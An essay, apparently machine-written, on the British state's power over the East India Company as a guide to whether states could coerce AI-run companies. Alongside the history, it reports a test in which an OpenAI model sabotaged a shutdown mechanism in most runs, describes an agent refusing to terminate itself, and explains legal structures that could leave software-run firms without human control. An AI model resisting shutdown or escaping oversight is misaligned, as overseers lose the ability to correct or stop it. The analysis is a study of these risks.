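# The British state's coercive power over the East India Company, and whether states would keep such power over AI-run entities

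## The Company, the Crown and AI-run entities

The East India Company ("the Company") was an English, later British, trading company that received its royal charter in 1600 and went on to rule much of India. Its army had 250,000 men by the early nineteenth century, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, and was at times larger than Britain's regular army. In 1858 Parliament passed an Act transferring the Company's territories and troops to the Crown (the British state). The Company protested but complied, and no regiment took up arms to keep it in power.

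Judged by the number of soldiers alone, this outcome is odd. Lawyers have worked out how software might control a company, and a few start-ups let AI systems run small businesses. A government may one day have to make a much stronger AI-run organisation obey, as Britain did with the Company. Whether it could do so depends on what gave the British state its power over the Company, and on how much of that would still work against an organisation with no people in charge.

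### How the Company was built

The charter gave the Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Its shareholders elected directors, who met in London and appointed the senior officials. The directors sent instructions by sailing ship, and a reply could take a year. In India, governors at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay ran the Company's settlements and later its provinces. From 1774 the governor at Calcutta, as governor-general, had some authority over the other two.

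Each governor's territory (Bengal, Madras and Bombay) was called a "presidency" and had its own army. The presidency armies, as historians call them, began as small parties of guards at trading posts and grew from the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. In 1765, after a run of victories, the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes and customs duties in Bengal, India's richest province. This gave the trading firm the income of a government. By the mid-1850s, according to the National Army Museum, it governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

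British India had three kinds of soldiers. The great majority of the presidency armies were sepoys, Indian soldiers under European officers. The Company also enlisted white soldiers, known as Company Europeans, in a few separate regiments. Crown troops were regiments of the regular British Army that the government lent to India in times of need, usually at the Company's expense. The state therefore had its own soldiers in India alongside the Company's.

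### Strength, reach and will

Coercive superiority here means a state's ability to make an organisation obey by force or the threat of it, without losses the state can't bear. A state can have more force than an organisation and still lack this ability, because it can't get its army to where it is needed or because it has good reasons not to strike.

The Company had far more soldiers in India than the Crown did, but it was still within the British state's reach. Its army in Bengal could not threaten Parliament without being shipped halfway round the world, while its directors worked in the City of London, a short ride from Westminster. Governments long had reasons to leave the Company alone rather than use force, however. At one time customs duties on its imports brought in a tenth of the Exchequer's revenue, according to the National Army Museum, and the state kept its distance while the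 profits lasted.

The same gaps could appear with AI. Any modern state has more force than a start-up, but an air force is of little use against software that runs on rented servers in five countries. A government that had come to depend on that software to collect taxes also might not want to switch it off, even if it could.

The words about cost matter too, because a state that could destroy an organisation only by wrecking its own economy would not have coercive superiority over it in any useful sense. Obedience does not prove that a state has this superiority, since people can give way because they fear force, because they accept that the law binds them, or because they have been offered decent terms. The Company's quiet surrender in 1858 is what one would expect if the state could have crushed it, but also if nobody on the Company's side ever thought of fighting.

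### Companies without people in charge

An AI-run entity is a company or other organisation in which AI systems make the decisions and no human has effective control. A firm that uses AI for nearly all its work is not AI-run if its founder can overrule the software, replace it or empty the bank account, and would in practice know when to do so. A director who signs whatever the software puts in front of him, and could not judge it if he tried, does not have effective control. Many arrangements will fall between these two cases.

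American company law may already allow an entity to be controlled entirely by software. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, are not personally liable for its debts and can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how to leave an LLC under the control of an algorithm. A founder forms the company as its only member, has it adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular software system determines, and transfers to it the machines and intellectual property that the software needs. The founder then resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, as the software directs. The software can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is an automated escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal have performed.

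Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the argument, thinks that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid this by forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. He adds that a single permissive state would be enough, because other American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed. He does not claim that such a company would be beyond the law, since regulators could still act against it and the state could sue to dissolve it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, writes that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. The dispute is over what the statutes permit, and Bayern is more convincing at least on the practical point that courts would find the two-company version hard to police. But legal capacity is a small part of power,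 because an LLC would also need money and computers to threaten anyone.

A more recent proposal keeps humans as owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the difficulty of establishing which AI did what when agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish. It proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that AIs run and identifiable humans own, with the owners' names on a public record. Whichever AI holds the company's master cryptographic key can spend its money and bind it to contracts. That AI can also issue narrower digital permissions to other AIs, for example to make purchases up to $100. Each action is signed, so an investigator could trace it back through the chain of permissions to the company and then to its owner. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested.

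An A-corp would be an AI-run entity only if its owner had no effective control over it. Arbel and colleagues expect this to be common, since the case for the new form is that people cannot watch their agents closely. The state would always have someone to summon, but that person might neither know what the company was doing nor be able to stop it easily.

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has considered something similar. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs and one member would be responsible for keeping the company adequately funded. Such companies could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, could not go into banking, and would have to log their activities. Officials could suspend them or ask a court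 to dissolve them. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs the firm leading the work, so they write as advocates. They argue mainly that a ban would drive the activity offshore, out of reach of any court, which is a fairly pessimistic view of the state's coercive superiority.

### AI-run businesses in late 2026

None of the AI-run businesses that reporters or their own makers had described by November 2026 has significant power. They are small, and where the legal position is clear, people or ordinary companies own them.

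The best documented AI-run entities belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses. It began with an AI-run vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models. Anthropic described a small vending business as a good preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves", and none had yet made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

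In April 2026 the firm opened Andon Market, a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. Andon signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna found painters, hired two full-time workers and chose the stock. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

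Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson claims that its businesses have no human decision-makers at all (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but SFGate's reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, the agent orders tinned seafood and changes work schedules without prior approval, but reports a broken checkout tool to "the Board". An AI's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but it is quite possible that people review larger matters and not small orders.

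The legal position is much clearer. Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff, and in a launch statement quoted by blooloop it called the shop "a controlled experiment". When Luna decided in August to dismiss a worker, Andon was the legal employer (Barmann, 2026, *AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*). Andon also signed the lease for its café in Stockholm before handing the running to an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Andon does not expect this arrangement to last. In the same launch statement, it predicted that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop".

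Lichtenberg reports that another Andon agent refused when a journalist at Fortune asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The journalist was a customer, and a shop manager has to refuse such requests from customers to be useful. The refusal may look like defiance, but it doesn't show whether Andon could have switched the agent off.

Other ventures handle somewhat more money. Skyfall AI, also in San Francisco, has bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports mixed results. One business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. According to both Stanciuc and Skyfall AI's press release, a human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions.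 The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes start-ups with founders and no employees. At one of them, a biotech firm, two human founders assigned an agent to manage the construction of a laboratory on a budget of about $500,000, and the agent buys instruments and instructs contractors.

The closest reported case of a company with no human behind it involves an AI agent named Manfred. Its developer says that on 1 May 2026 the agent formed its own American LLC, obtained a tax number and opened a bank account, without human instruction at any step. Claw Times repeats this without independent confirmation. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) notes that American banks must identify the human beneficial owners of a business account, and Manfred has no passport, so a person is probably legally behind the company. The bank's identity check matters most here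 because Delaware and Wyoming, for instance, register LLCs without asking who owns them. Setting up such companies is also becoming routine. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertises a service that lets a customer's agent form an LLC and open its bank account in one conversation.

The gift shop's losses offer little reassurance, because Andon's agents went from running a vending machine to hiring staff in about a year. In September 2026 the firm opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that it says can run any company. But nobody can yet observe how a powerful AI-run entity responds when a state threatens it.

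### What can stand in for the missing case

The evidence has to come from two other groups, and neither is a close match. One is AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build AI models and are run by people. Unlike Luna, they have large sums of money, access to enormous numbers of chips, and customers who would miss them. Governments' dealings with them are therefore good evidence of whether a state can reach the machines and the money, and whether it would hesitate to hurt a firm it relies on. They are poor evidence of how an AI-run entity would respond to a threat, because developers have executives who want to avoid prison and employees who can resign or talk to the police.

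Uncontrolled agents are AI systems acting outside the authority of those who deployed them, with or without a legal entity. Arbel and colleagues note that a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. They also cite a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers changed the instruction from "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". Such tests are evidence of what software may do without authorisation, and real escapes can help show how hard it is to find and stop. But they provide little evidence about an organisation that has built up property, suppliers and customers over years, as the Company had.

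The categories can also overlap. An uncontrolled agent that took over a company and kept its human owners from interfering would make that company an AI-run entity. But an AI-run entity can also arise without an agent escaping control. If a founder followed Bayern's four steps, the software would be doing what the founder had authorised, and there might be no human left with the right to stop it.

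## The Company's army before 1857

The Company's three presidency armies together had about 18,000 men in 1763 and more than eight times as many by 1805. The totals for those two years in the table below are sums of the figures for each army in the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*. The higher figure for 1824, which is actually from 1823, and the figure for 1857 come from Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company* (2022).

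| Year | Men | What the figure includes | More than the British regular army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1763 | 18,230 | The three presidency armies | No |
| 1796 | about 70,000 | 57,000 Indian and 13,000 British soldiers, probably including Crown troops | No |
| 1805 | 154,500 | The three presidency armies | Probably not |
| 1824 | 200,000 to 237,000 | The three presidency armies | Probably |
| 1844 | 250,030 | 235,446 Indian and 14,584 European soldiers | Yes |
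| 1857 | about 275,000 | Over 230,000 sepoys and about 45,000 British soldiers, probably including Crown troops | Probably |

Britain was at war with France in 1796 and 1805 and had well over 100,000 regulars. After Waterloo it cut its army sharply, while the Company's kept growing. Cartwright puts the Company's army ahead in the 1830s and 1840s, and the claim that it was larger than Britain's is safest for those decades. The claim is a little less certain for 1824 and 1857, partly because many totals count Crown troops in India as the Company's when they should be counted as Britain's. Some totals for 1857 reach 350,000, but they also include local contingents and nearly 39,000 military police.

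Popular histories often make a much bolder claim, that the Company had 260,000 men by 1803, twice as many as the British Army. Open Magazine's *The First Predator* gives the 260,000 figure. A Lowy Institute review of William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* gives nearly 200,000 for the same year and still calls this twice the British Army, but the two totals can't both be twice the size of the same army.

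The figure of 260,000 for 1803 is very hard to fit with the other counts. Ingram (1973), in *The role of the Indian Army*, reports that Henry Dundas, the minister responsible for India, calculated that there were about 112,000 troops in the country in 1799, including Crown regiments. The Company would have had to more than double that number in four years and then lose 100,000 men by 1805. Even in 1823 it had only about 237,000. The 260,000 figure fits the 1840s or 1850s much better, and the National Army Museum's 250,000 for the early nineteenth century also seems a couple of decades too early. An army of 154,500 would have been twice the size of Britain's only if Britain had about 77,000 regulars, and it had far more during the war with Napoleon.

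### Three armies, mostly of sepoys

Even the reliable totals overstate the Company's strength, because no commander could use all these men as one force. Each of the three presidency armies had its own commander-in-chief. They developed far apart and, as Cartwright notes, had their own traditions and rivalries. According to Ingram, sepoys disliked serving outside their presidency and refused to go overseas. The Company could conquer its neighbours in India with these armies, but it would have struggled to assemble them in one place.

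The army was also slow to assemble. In 1798 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, demanded an immediate invasion of the southern kingdom of Mysore. The commander-in-chief at Madras replied that he would need six months to prepare an attack and three months just to mobilise for defence. Ingram partly blames the officers' private trade in bullocks, which the army depended on for transport.

Indian soldiers outnumbered Europeans in the Company's armies by roughly seven to one. From 1765 the Company barred Indians from officer rank, so a few Europeans commanded a very large number of Indians. By late 1787 the Company had a little over 1,800 officers.

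In January 1787 the Company had 5,223 European privates in India, more than a third short of the 8,208 it was supposed to have, according to the returns in an anonymous pamphlet of 1788, *Review of the Contest, concerning Four New Regiments*. By 1799 its European infantry was down to about 4,000 men.

The balance between Europeans and sepoys mattered because the British in India did not fully trust the sepoys. In Ingram's account, the main job of the Company's European infantry was to police the Bengal army. Whenever Wellesley, the governor-general, enlarged the Company's army, he asked London for more Crown troops to watch over it, usually one European for every four or five sepoys. In 1800 he had at least 90,000 Indian soldiers and wanted 30,000 Europeans, arguing that up to a third of the Europeans would be unfit for duty at any time. Dundas refused, and complained that it was absurd to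 need a bigger army each time the British defeated a dangerous enemy. Each new sepoy regiment made the Company stronger against Indian states but, in Wellesley's view, more dependent on the Crown, and a headcount does not show that dependence.

### What the Company needed from the Crown

The Company hired Crown regiments because it could not raise enough good European infantry itself. Under an Act of 1781, it paid the king 200,000 rupees a year for each 1,000-man regiment it requested. According to an 1850s gazetteer reproduced by The Victorian Web, the Crown had 963 officers and 27,149 other ranks in India by 1845, almost twice the number of Europeans in the Company's own forces a year earlier.

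At the end of the eighteenth century, these regiments lost so many men to disease that they needed 2,000 recruits a year just to stay up to strength. Any European force in India, whoever owned it, would have wasted away within a few years if ships from Britain had stopped bringing recruits.

The Company also depended on the state for its own European recruits. It needed the king's permission to enlist men in Britain, where it competed for them with the British Army, whose headquarters, the Horse Guards, did what it could to obstruct the Company. In August 1787 the directors, who were about 2,500 men short, asked leave to recruit up to 1,500 and waited more than a month for an answer. The pamphlet of 1788 called the delay "very reprehensible" and hinted, while claiming to reject the idea, that ministers might have meant to pressure the Company into taking royal regiments instead. By the late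 1790s the Company was filling places with foreigners recruited at the Cape of Good Hope, whose loyalty Wellesley doubted.

The state could also hold back weapons. In February 1794, with Britain at war, Dundas diverted 5,000 sets of muskets and equipment to the government's stores after they had been loaded on ships bound for Bengal.

The Company had a small navy, the Bombay Marine, and merchant ships that typically carried 30 to 36 guns. These could fight off pirates but not a French fleet. The French captured Madras in 1746, and the Company got it back only because British diplomats exchanged it for a fortress in Canada at the peace of 1748. In later wars the Royal Navy controlled much of the Indian Ocean, and Britain sent ships and soldiers whenever France threatened the Company's ports. French privateers based at Mauritius still did enough damage around 1800 to cause an outcry among Calcutta's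 merchants.

The Crown controlled the Company's supply of European soldiers, its shipping and some of its arms, but the sepoys and most of the money came from India. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, attributes much of the Company's success to its control of the fertile lands along the Ganges, whose taxes paid for a regular army while its rivals increasingly relied on mercenaries. Indian bankers also lent it money. Ministers in London could fairly easily cut off the supply of European soldiers, but they had no comparable way to stop the sepoys' pay.

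### Mutinies against the Company

The Company's authority over its officers was also weaker than its army lists suggest. An early example is the revolt at Bombay, which the Crown had handed to the Company in 1668. Captain Richard Keigwin, who commanded the garrison, and his men were angry at cuts in pay and spending. In December 1683 he arrested the deputy governor and declared that he held the island for King Charles II. He governed it for almost a year. The king did not want the island on those terms, and in November 1684 Keigwin surrendered in exchange for a pardon to Sir Thomas Grantham, who had come with royal authority.

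Keigwin had taken the island from the Company with a small garrison, but he claimed to hold it for the king, so he had little ground for resisting an officer who carried the king's orders. The episode is weak evidence of the Crown's military reach, because Grantham offered a pardon and did not have to storm the fort, but it is better evidence that even rebels against the Company looked to the Crown for their authority.

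In 1766, Company officers in Bengal mutinied over a cut to their field allowance, called *batta*. The episode is sometimes called the White Mutiny, though that name more often refers to the protest by the Company's European troops in 1859 to 1861. An Indian ruler had doubled the allowance while the officers were in his service, and they had grown used to the higher rate. In peacetime the Company decided it could no longer afford the extra payment, and Robert Clive, the governor of Bengal, cut it from January 1766. About 200 officers secretly agreed to resign on the same day. Each promised to forfeit £500 if he went back before the Company restored the allowance, and civilians in Calcutta sent 140,000 rupees to support them.

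The officers chose a time when a Maratha army was threatening to invade and Clive could not easily do without them. But he refused to bargain, sent for officers from other stations and asked his commanders to make sure the sepoys' Indian officers were loyal. The Indian officers indicated that they would fire on the mutineers if they had to. At the fort of Monghyr, when European soldiers took up arms and seemed about to join their officers, a loyal captain brought up two battalions of sepoys and had them seize a battery overlooking the barracks. The Europeans went back to their quarters without a shot being fired. Clive later gave the sepoys there two months' double pay.

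Most of the officers returned to duty. Clive dismissed a small number, filled vacancies with men from the Madras army, and brought the senior officer at Monghyr, Sir Robert Fletcher, before a court martial, which dismissed him. The Company could use sepoys against its white officers, and having three separate armies helped it replace officers in one with officers from another. Much of the record comes from Clive's secretary, Henry Strachey, and probably flatters Clive, but this main lesson does not depend on Clive's conduct.

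### Who pays for the king's regiments?

In 1784 Parliament set up the Board of Control, a body of ministers and other royal appointees, to supervise the Company's government of India. Dundas dominated the Board. In October 1787, when war with France seemed likely, he told the Company's chairman that the king would raise four regiments for India, with 2,840 privates in all. The chairman refused to give the directors even a day to consider, and they accepted by ten votes to nine.

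The war did not come, and the directors changed their minds. They objected first to the cost. According to the pamphlet of 1788, the new regiments would cost over £50,000 a year more than the same number of recruits in the Company's own service. The directors were also concerned for their officers, because an officer with the king's commission outranked any Company officer of the same grade, even one who had served much longer. The offer let the directors nominate 78 Company officers for places in the new regiments, but the king would appoint 86 others, many of them newly promoted. More than 1,800 Company officers would then rank below men with less service. On 5 December the directors voted 14 to 7 to protest.

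The legal argument was about whether the Company had requested the regiments, because the Act of 1781 made it pay for those sent at its "requisition". The pamphlet's author, who called himself a friend of the Company, pointed out that the directors had only consented to receive regiments that the king had already decided to raise. He added that in 1785 the Board itself had cut the Company's proposed number of European infantry in Bengal and had considered about 5,000 Europeans enough there in peacetime. His deepest worry was that if the king could raise regiments and charge them to India, he might have an army that Parliament neither voted for nor paid for.

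This account is partisan, but its point about Parliament was serious, because control of the army's money was Parliament's main protection against a king with soldiers. Dundas refused to discuss withdrawing the regiments, and the Board announced that it would arrange ships for them at the Company's expense.

William Pitt, the prime minister, settled the matter with the Declaratory Act of 1788, which confirmed that the Board could send the king's troops to India when it thought fit and make the Company pay for them out of Indian revenue. A declaratory act states what the law already means, so formally the Board had held this power since 1784. Dundas later conceded that the Company's own revenues could not be made to pay for more than 10,000 men. The rest would have to be paid for from the revenues of Oudh, an allied state in northern India, and of Ceylon.

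The government won by only a thin majority, and Pitt and Dundas had to accept amendments that stopped ministers from gaining more jobs to hand out. Ingram judges that Dundas never again risked a clash with the Company in the House of Commons. The government now had a clear right to send soldiers at the Company's expense, but it lacked the votes, or perhaps the nerve, to take over the Company's own soldiers.

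### The failed merger

Besides payment, Dundas wanted one imperial army that he could send anywhere in the East, because he believed that Britain's future wealth depended on India and that France would attack there first. Sepoys who would not board ships were of limited use for this. In 1786 he sent Charles Cornwallis to India as governor-general with a plan to merge the Company's army with the king's. The Company's officers would receive royal commissions valid only in India, and the Company would pay for 5,000 more troops from Britain to replace an equal number of sepoys. Cornwallis dropped the plan soon after he arrived because he thought the army needed reorganising and retraining before it could take on such a role.

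He revived it in the early 1790s, after the army had performed badly in a war against Mysore. By then he also wanted to end the officers' profiteering. When his intentions became known, the officers formed a committee to fight their case in London and, as Ingram puts it, "all but refused to fulfil any duties". They held out until Sir John Shore, the next governor-general, agreed to ignore the orders he had been given to cut their allowances. Shore then doubted the army's loyalty and competence, and he could not risk a general war.

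The officers had good reasons to resist a merger with the British Army, because it threatened both their income and their prospects of promotion. They had gone to India to make enough money to live respectably in Britain, and few managed it. About 280 cadets a year went out between 1793 and 1808, and only one in four came home. Those who survived relied on allowances, plunder, trade and loans to Indian princes. They rose by seniority, which protected them from being overtaken by richer or better-connected newcomers. In the British Army, officers commonly bought their promotions or got them through influential friends, and a man without money or connections could wait a very long time.

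The Company backed its officers even though they caused it a lot of trouble. The directors chose the cadets, and this patronage was one of their most valuable assets. They also suspected, rightly in Dundas's case, that losing their European regiments would be the first step towards losing their political power, which would leave them paying for wars they had no say in. Both the Company and its officers saw the army as a police force for India, whereas Dundas planned foreign expeditions that would be paid for out of Indian revenue.

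Dundas hoped to make a smaller change by moving only the Company's four remaining European regiments into the king's army or the Company's artillery. In 1799 he was willing to let the directors raise four new sepoy regiments in return, so that they would lose no patronage. But he told Wellesley that he was "not disposed to resume the contest again" without a better reason, and he left office without finding one. The force he finally ordered from India to Egypt reached Cairo long after the French there had surrendered.

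### The Madras officers in 1809

The largest mutiny by white officers came in the Madras army in 1809, after the civilian governor tried to introduce reforms. In *Christina Welsch. The Company's Sword*, a review of Welsch's history of the Company's soldiers, Hunt (2024) reports that over 90 per cent of the Madras army's white officers refused to sign an oath of loyalty to the governor. Some arrested their superiors and seized forts and their treasuries. At Srirangapatna, the former capital of Mysore, mutinous officers fired on troops loyal to the Company. The mutineers gave in after months of turmoil, by which time more than 300 people had died, most of them sepoys.

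Over 1,000 officers had supported the mutiny, but only three, all from Srirangapatna, faced charges. One lost his commission, another left with an honourable discharge, and the court acquitted the third. The authorities in London recalled the governor in disgrace, a harsher penalty than nearly all the officers received.

Three years earlier, sepoys at Vellore, also in the Madras presidency, had staged a violent but brief mutiny, and the Company had punished them with great bloodshed. In her chapter *Stratocracy* (2022), whose title means rule by officers, Welsch explains the contrast by arguing that the officers had used Vellore to persuade civilians that only white officers with experience of sepoys could keep them loyal. In 1809 the officers warned that a government which rejected their demands would break their hold over the sepoys and bring about another Vellore. For decades afterwards,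 she writes, military officials used the same argument to overrule civilians.

The argument protected the officers even when they were the ones in revolt. A governor who punished a thousand of them would have had to find others to command the sepoys, and he would have been blamed for any sepoy mutiny that followed. The threat could work even if it was false, because the British might lose their rule in India by testing it. There was evidence against it from 1766, when the sepoys had stood by the governor and helped him put down a revolt by their own white officers. But that had been a short dispute over pay, long before Vellore, and a nervous governor could reasonably doubt that the sepoys would side with him again.

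Welsch's account explains the leniency of 1809 better than a shortage of force alone would, because the mutineers had already given in and the most dangerous part was over when the Company chose not to punish them. Fear of the sepoys was also only one of several things that protected the officers. According to Hunt, they had supporters in Britain, used the press skilfully and, with their friends, controlled the courts martial that tried their colleagues.

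It is less clear how much the argument explains over the longer run. Hunt notes that Welsch says little about the years from about 1810 to 1857, when the officers' influence supposedly blocked reform. The merger had also already failed in the 1790s, before Vellore. Ingram attributes that failure largely to patronage and to Dundas's weakness in the Commons. The officers' claim about the sepoys probably strengthened resistance that already had strong political support. The rebellion of 1857 discredited that claim, since it began among the sepoys those officers commanded.

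In 1788 the state established that it could make the Company pay for the king's troops, yet the Company still had its own army seventy years later. Ministers won the dispute over payment with one Act and a narrow majority. To take over the army, they would have had to overcome the directors, their friends in Parliament and officers who might stop work or turn on their superiors, while Britain depended on that army to hold India. Ministers never tried to impose a merger by force, so their failure to take over the army does not show that the state would have lost a fight. The officers wanted better terms under British rule and did not try to set up a power of their own. Their revolts in 1766 and 1809 collapsed within months.

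The Act changed the balance of force in India, though more slowly than a merger would have. In 1793 the Crown and the Company each had between 6,000 and 6,500 European infantry there. By 1799 the Crown had about 14,000, more than three times as many as the Company. India paid most of the cost of the Crown's troops.

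## Rebellion and the transfer of the army, 1857 to 1861

The Crown never fought the East India Company. In 1857 and 1858 Crown troops fought on the Company's side against Indian rebels, many of them sepoys from the Company's own Bengal army. Parliament then took over the Company's territories and armies by passing an Act. The Company's own troops and its Indian allies did much of the fighting in the critical months of 1857, so the Crown's regiments and the Royal Navy did not save British rule by themselves. The power those Crown forces held in India by 1858 partly explains why the Company gave way.

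### Where the soldiers were in May 1857

On 10 May 1857 sepoys at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, rose against their officers. They reached Delhi the next day and declared the Mughal emperor their ruler. The immediate grievance was new rifle cartridges, which the sepoys believed were greased with cow and pig fat, offensive to Hindus and Muslims respectively. In *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, David (2001) argues that the deeper causes of the mutiny in the Bengal Army, the Company's largest, were low pay, poor prospects and worsening relations with the officers, and that the leading mutineers hoped for better service under Indian rulers. Most historians give more weight to religion.

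Within six weeks, nearly half the regular Indian units of the Bengal army had wholly or partly mutinied or been disbanded. David estimates that about 36,000 men of its regular infantry mutinied during the rebellion and that the British disarmed another 21,000, often before they had done anything. Fewer than 6,000 stayed loyal and kept their arms.

There were about 43,000 European troops in India when the rebellion began, 24,000 in Crown regiments and 19,000 in the Company's service. They were badly placed to stop it. David's list of stations shows 16 Crown infantry regiments in the Bengal command, two of them in Burma and nine in or near the Punjab, the recently conquered province in the north-west. Only two, at Dinapore and Lucknow, were stationed along the Ganges in the some 800 miles between Calcutta and Agra. Delhi had no European regiment. May and June are the hottest months in northern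 India, and several regiments had gone up to the hills.

On 19 May 1857 the war secretary, Lord Panmure, told the House of Lords that recent news from India had given ministers no fears for the empire there, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The rebels had by then held Delhi for eight days, but London did not know, because news of the outbreak took forty days to arrive by steamer and telegraph, according to the University of Sussex's *Mobilising an Empire* (2016). Soldiers travelled much more slowly than news, so for the first few months the British in India had to manage with the troops already there and any they could borrow from nearby.

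### The recapture of Delhi

A small British force reached the ridge outside Delhi in June and spent the summer there, besieging the city while under constant attack itself. A British spy reported in mid-August that the rebels inside had nearly 18,000 mutinous soldiers and 33 guns. The British commander, Archdale Wilson, did not believe he could take Delhi without help from the south, and by September he knew none was coming.

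The best-known description of Wilson's army is in *Forty-One Years in India*, the memoirs of Roberts, then a young artillery officer and later a field marshal. Early in September Wilson had 8,748 men fit for duty, of whom 3,217 were British. He also had 2,200 men lent by the ruler of Kashmir and several hundred from the raja of Jhind. A participant's narrative, *Capture of the City*, gives higher figures of 3,766 Europeans in a force of 9,988, excluding the princes' troops. By either count, Europeans made up about 37 per cent of the regular force, and about 30 per cent once the Kashmir troops are included.

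Even these shares overstate the Crown's part, because many of the European soldiers belonged to the Company's army. Roberts lists the units that attacked on 14 September, so the Company's European troops can be distinguished from the Crown's.

| Column | Crown troops | Company Europeans | Indian and Gurkha troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 250 | 450 |
| Second | 250 | 250 | 350 |
| Third | 200 | none | 750 |
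| Reserve | 250 | none | 750, and 300 from Jhind |

In the three columns that stormed the walls and the Kashmir gate, 750 of the 2,800 men were Crown soldiers, and more than half were Punjabis, Sikhs and Gurkhas in the Company's service. Another 200 Crown riflemen covered the advance. A fourth column of 860 men, mainly Gurkhas, Indian infantry and soldiers taken from the guard posts, attacked the suburbs with 1,200 men from Kashmir.

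Every Crown infantry regiment in the assault appears in David's list of units stationed in northern India on 10 May. No regiment sent from Britain after the outbreak had reached Delhi. The reinforcements had come mostly from the Punjab. John Lawrence, who governed the province for the Company, told Wilson that he had sent the last man he could spare.

The Crown regiments were still essential, because without them Wilson would have had too few European infantry to hold the ridge. The whole force was close to collapse, with nearly 3,000 men in hospital by 6 September. The Crown's 52nd Regiment had arrived with 600 healthy men and had 242 fit for duty three weeks later. Roberts adds that Sikhs in one of the main recruiting districts would not enlist until Delhi had fallen, and that even loyal Punjabis were wondering whether to stay with the British. The Punjabi troops who helped to take Delhi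 had joined before it was clear who would win, and if the British had retreated, the Company would probably have lost the support of many of their countrymen.

### Troops from China, the Cape and Britain

The first reinforcements to reach Calcutta by sea came from Britain's other wars and garrisons. Two Crown regiments returned from a war with Persia, and others came from Burma, Ceylon and Mauritius. Together with troops already on the spot, they allowed the British to recapture Cawnpore in July, though too late to save the garrison. A detachment of the Madras Fusiliers, a regiment of Europeans in the Company's service, had been among the first reinforcements to reach the town.

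Britain was also sending an army to China. Panmure had explained in May that it consisted of troops originally meant for India, and that four other regiments would go to India in their place. Several thousand of these soldiers now turned back towards Calcutta. Sir George Grey, the governor at the Cape, diverted troopships bound for China and sent some of his own garrison. According to *History of the Indian Navy*, the Cape alone provided three infantry regiments, two artillery batteries, 1,000 horses and £60,000 in coin. The money was useful because the rebels had looted many of the Company's treasuries.

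Troops from Britain began to leave in about the middle of July, and the voyage round the Cape took roughly three months, so they arrived too late to help take Delhi. In December, *Troops for India*, a list in New Zealand's Daily Southern Cross, gave a total of 72 vessels and 27,452 men. The subtotals do not add up exactly, and the list counts men sent, not men who had arrived, but it gives a fair idea of the scale.

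The Royal Navy carried only a small share of the troops. When an admiral suggested using the navy's steam battleships, Sir Charles Wood, the minister in charge of the navy, replied that hired transports would be quicker and more convenient, as Hansard records. Many of the transports were sailing ships. Steamers were faster in principle but had to keep stopping for coal, which Panmure gave as a reason for using sail. The navy's main contribution was to control the sea so completely that unarmed merchant ships could carry an army halfway round the world, and the rebels had no fleet to stop them.

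British troops could take the shortest route to India, across Egypt, only because the Ottoman sultan and his viceroy in Egypt allowed it. Sea power was no help in the crossing because the Suez Canal did not yet exist. Soldiers had to land at Alexandria, travel by railway and horse-drawn van to the Red Sea, and board another ship. The first small parties crossed in plain clothes, for which each man received £2, and passed as servants or second-class passengers. About 5,000 men eventually went this way. Britain's acting vice-consul at Alexandria warned that the operation would be "utterly impossible" if the viceroy quietly obstructed it.

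The arrangements for these troops also show how little the Company could do for itself. It had to request Crown regiments from the War Office through the Board of Control. In September the directors accepted a shipping company's offer to carry troops through Egypt before the government had agreed to the plan, and Robert Vernon Smith, the Board's president, rebuked them sharply. By late October the War Office had agreed to send a complete regiment by that route. The state was lending the Company these troops to save it, though, and they served the Company once they reached India. Sir John Ramsden, a junior war minister, told the Commons in August, according to Hansard, that the government put them under the Company's orders, in the numbers the Company had requested.

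### Lucknow and the end of the fighting

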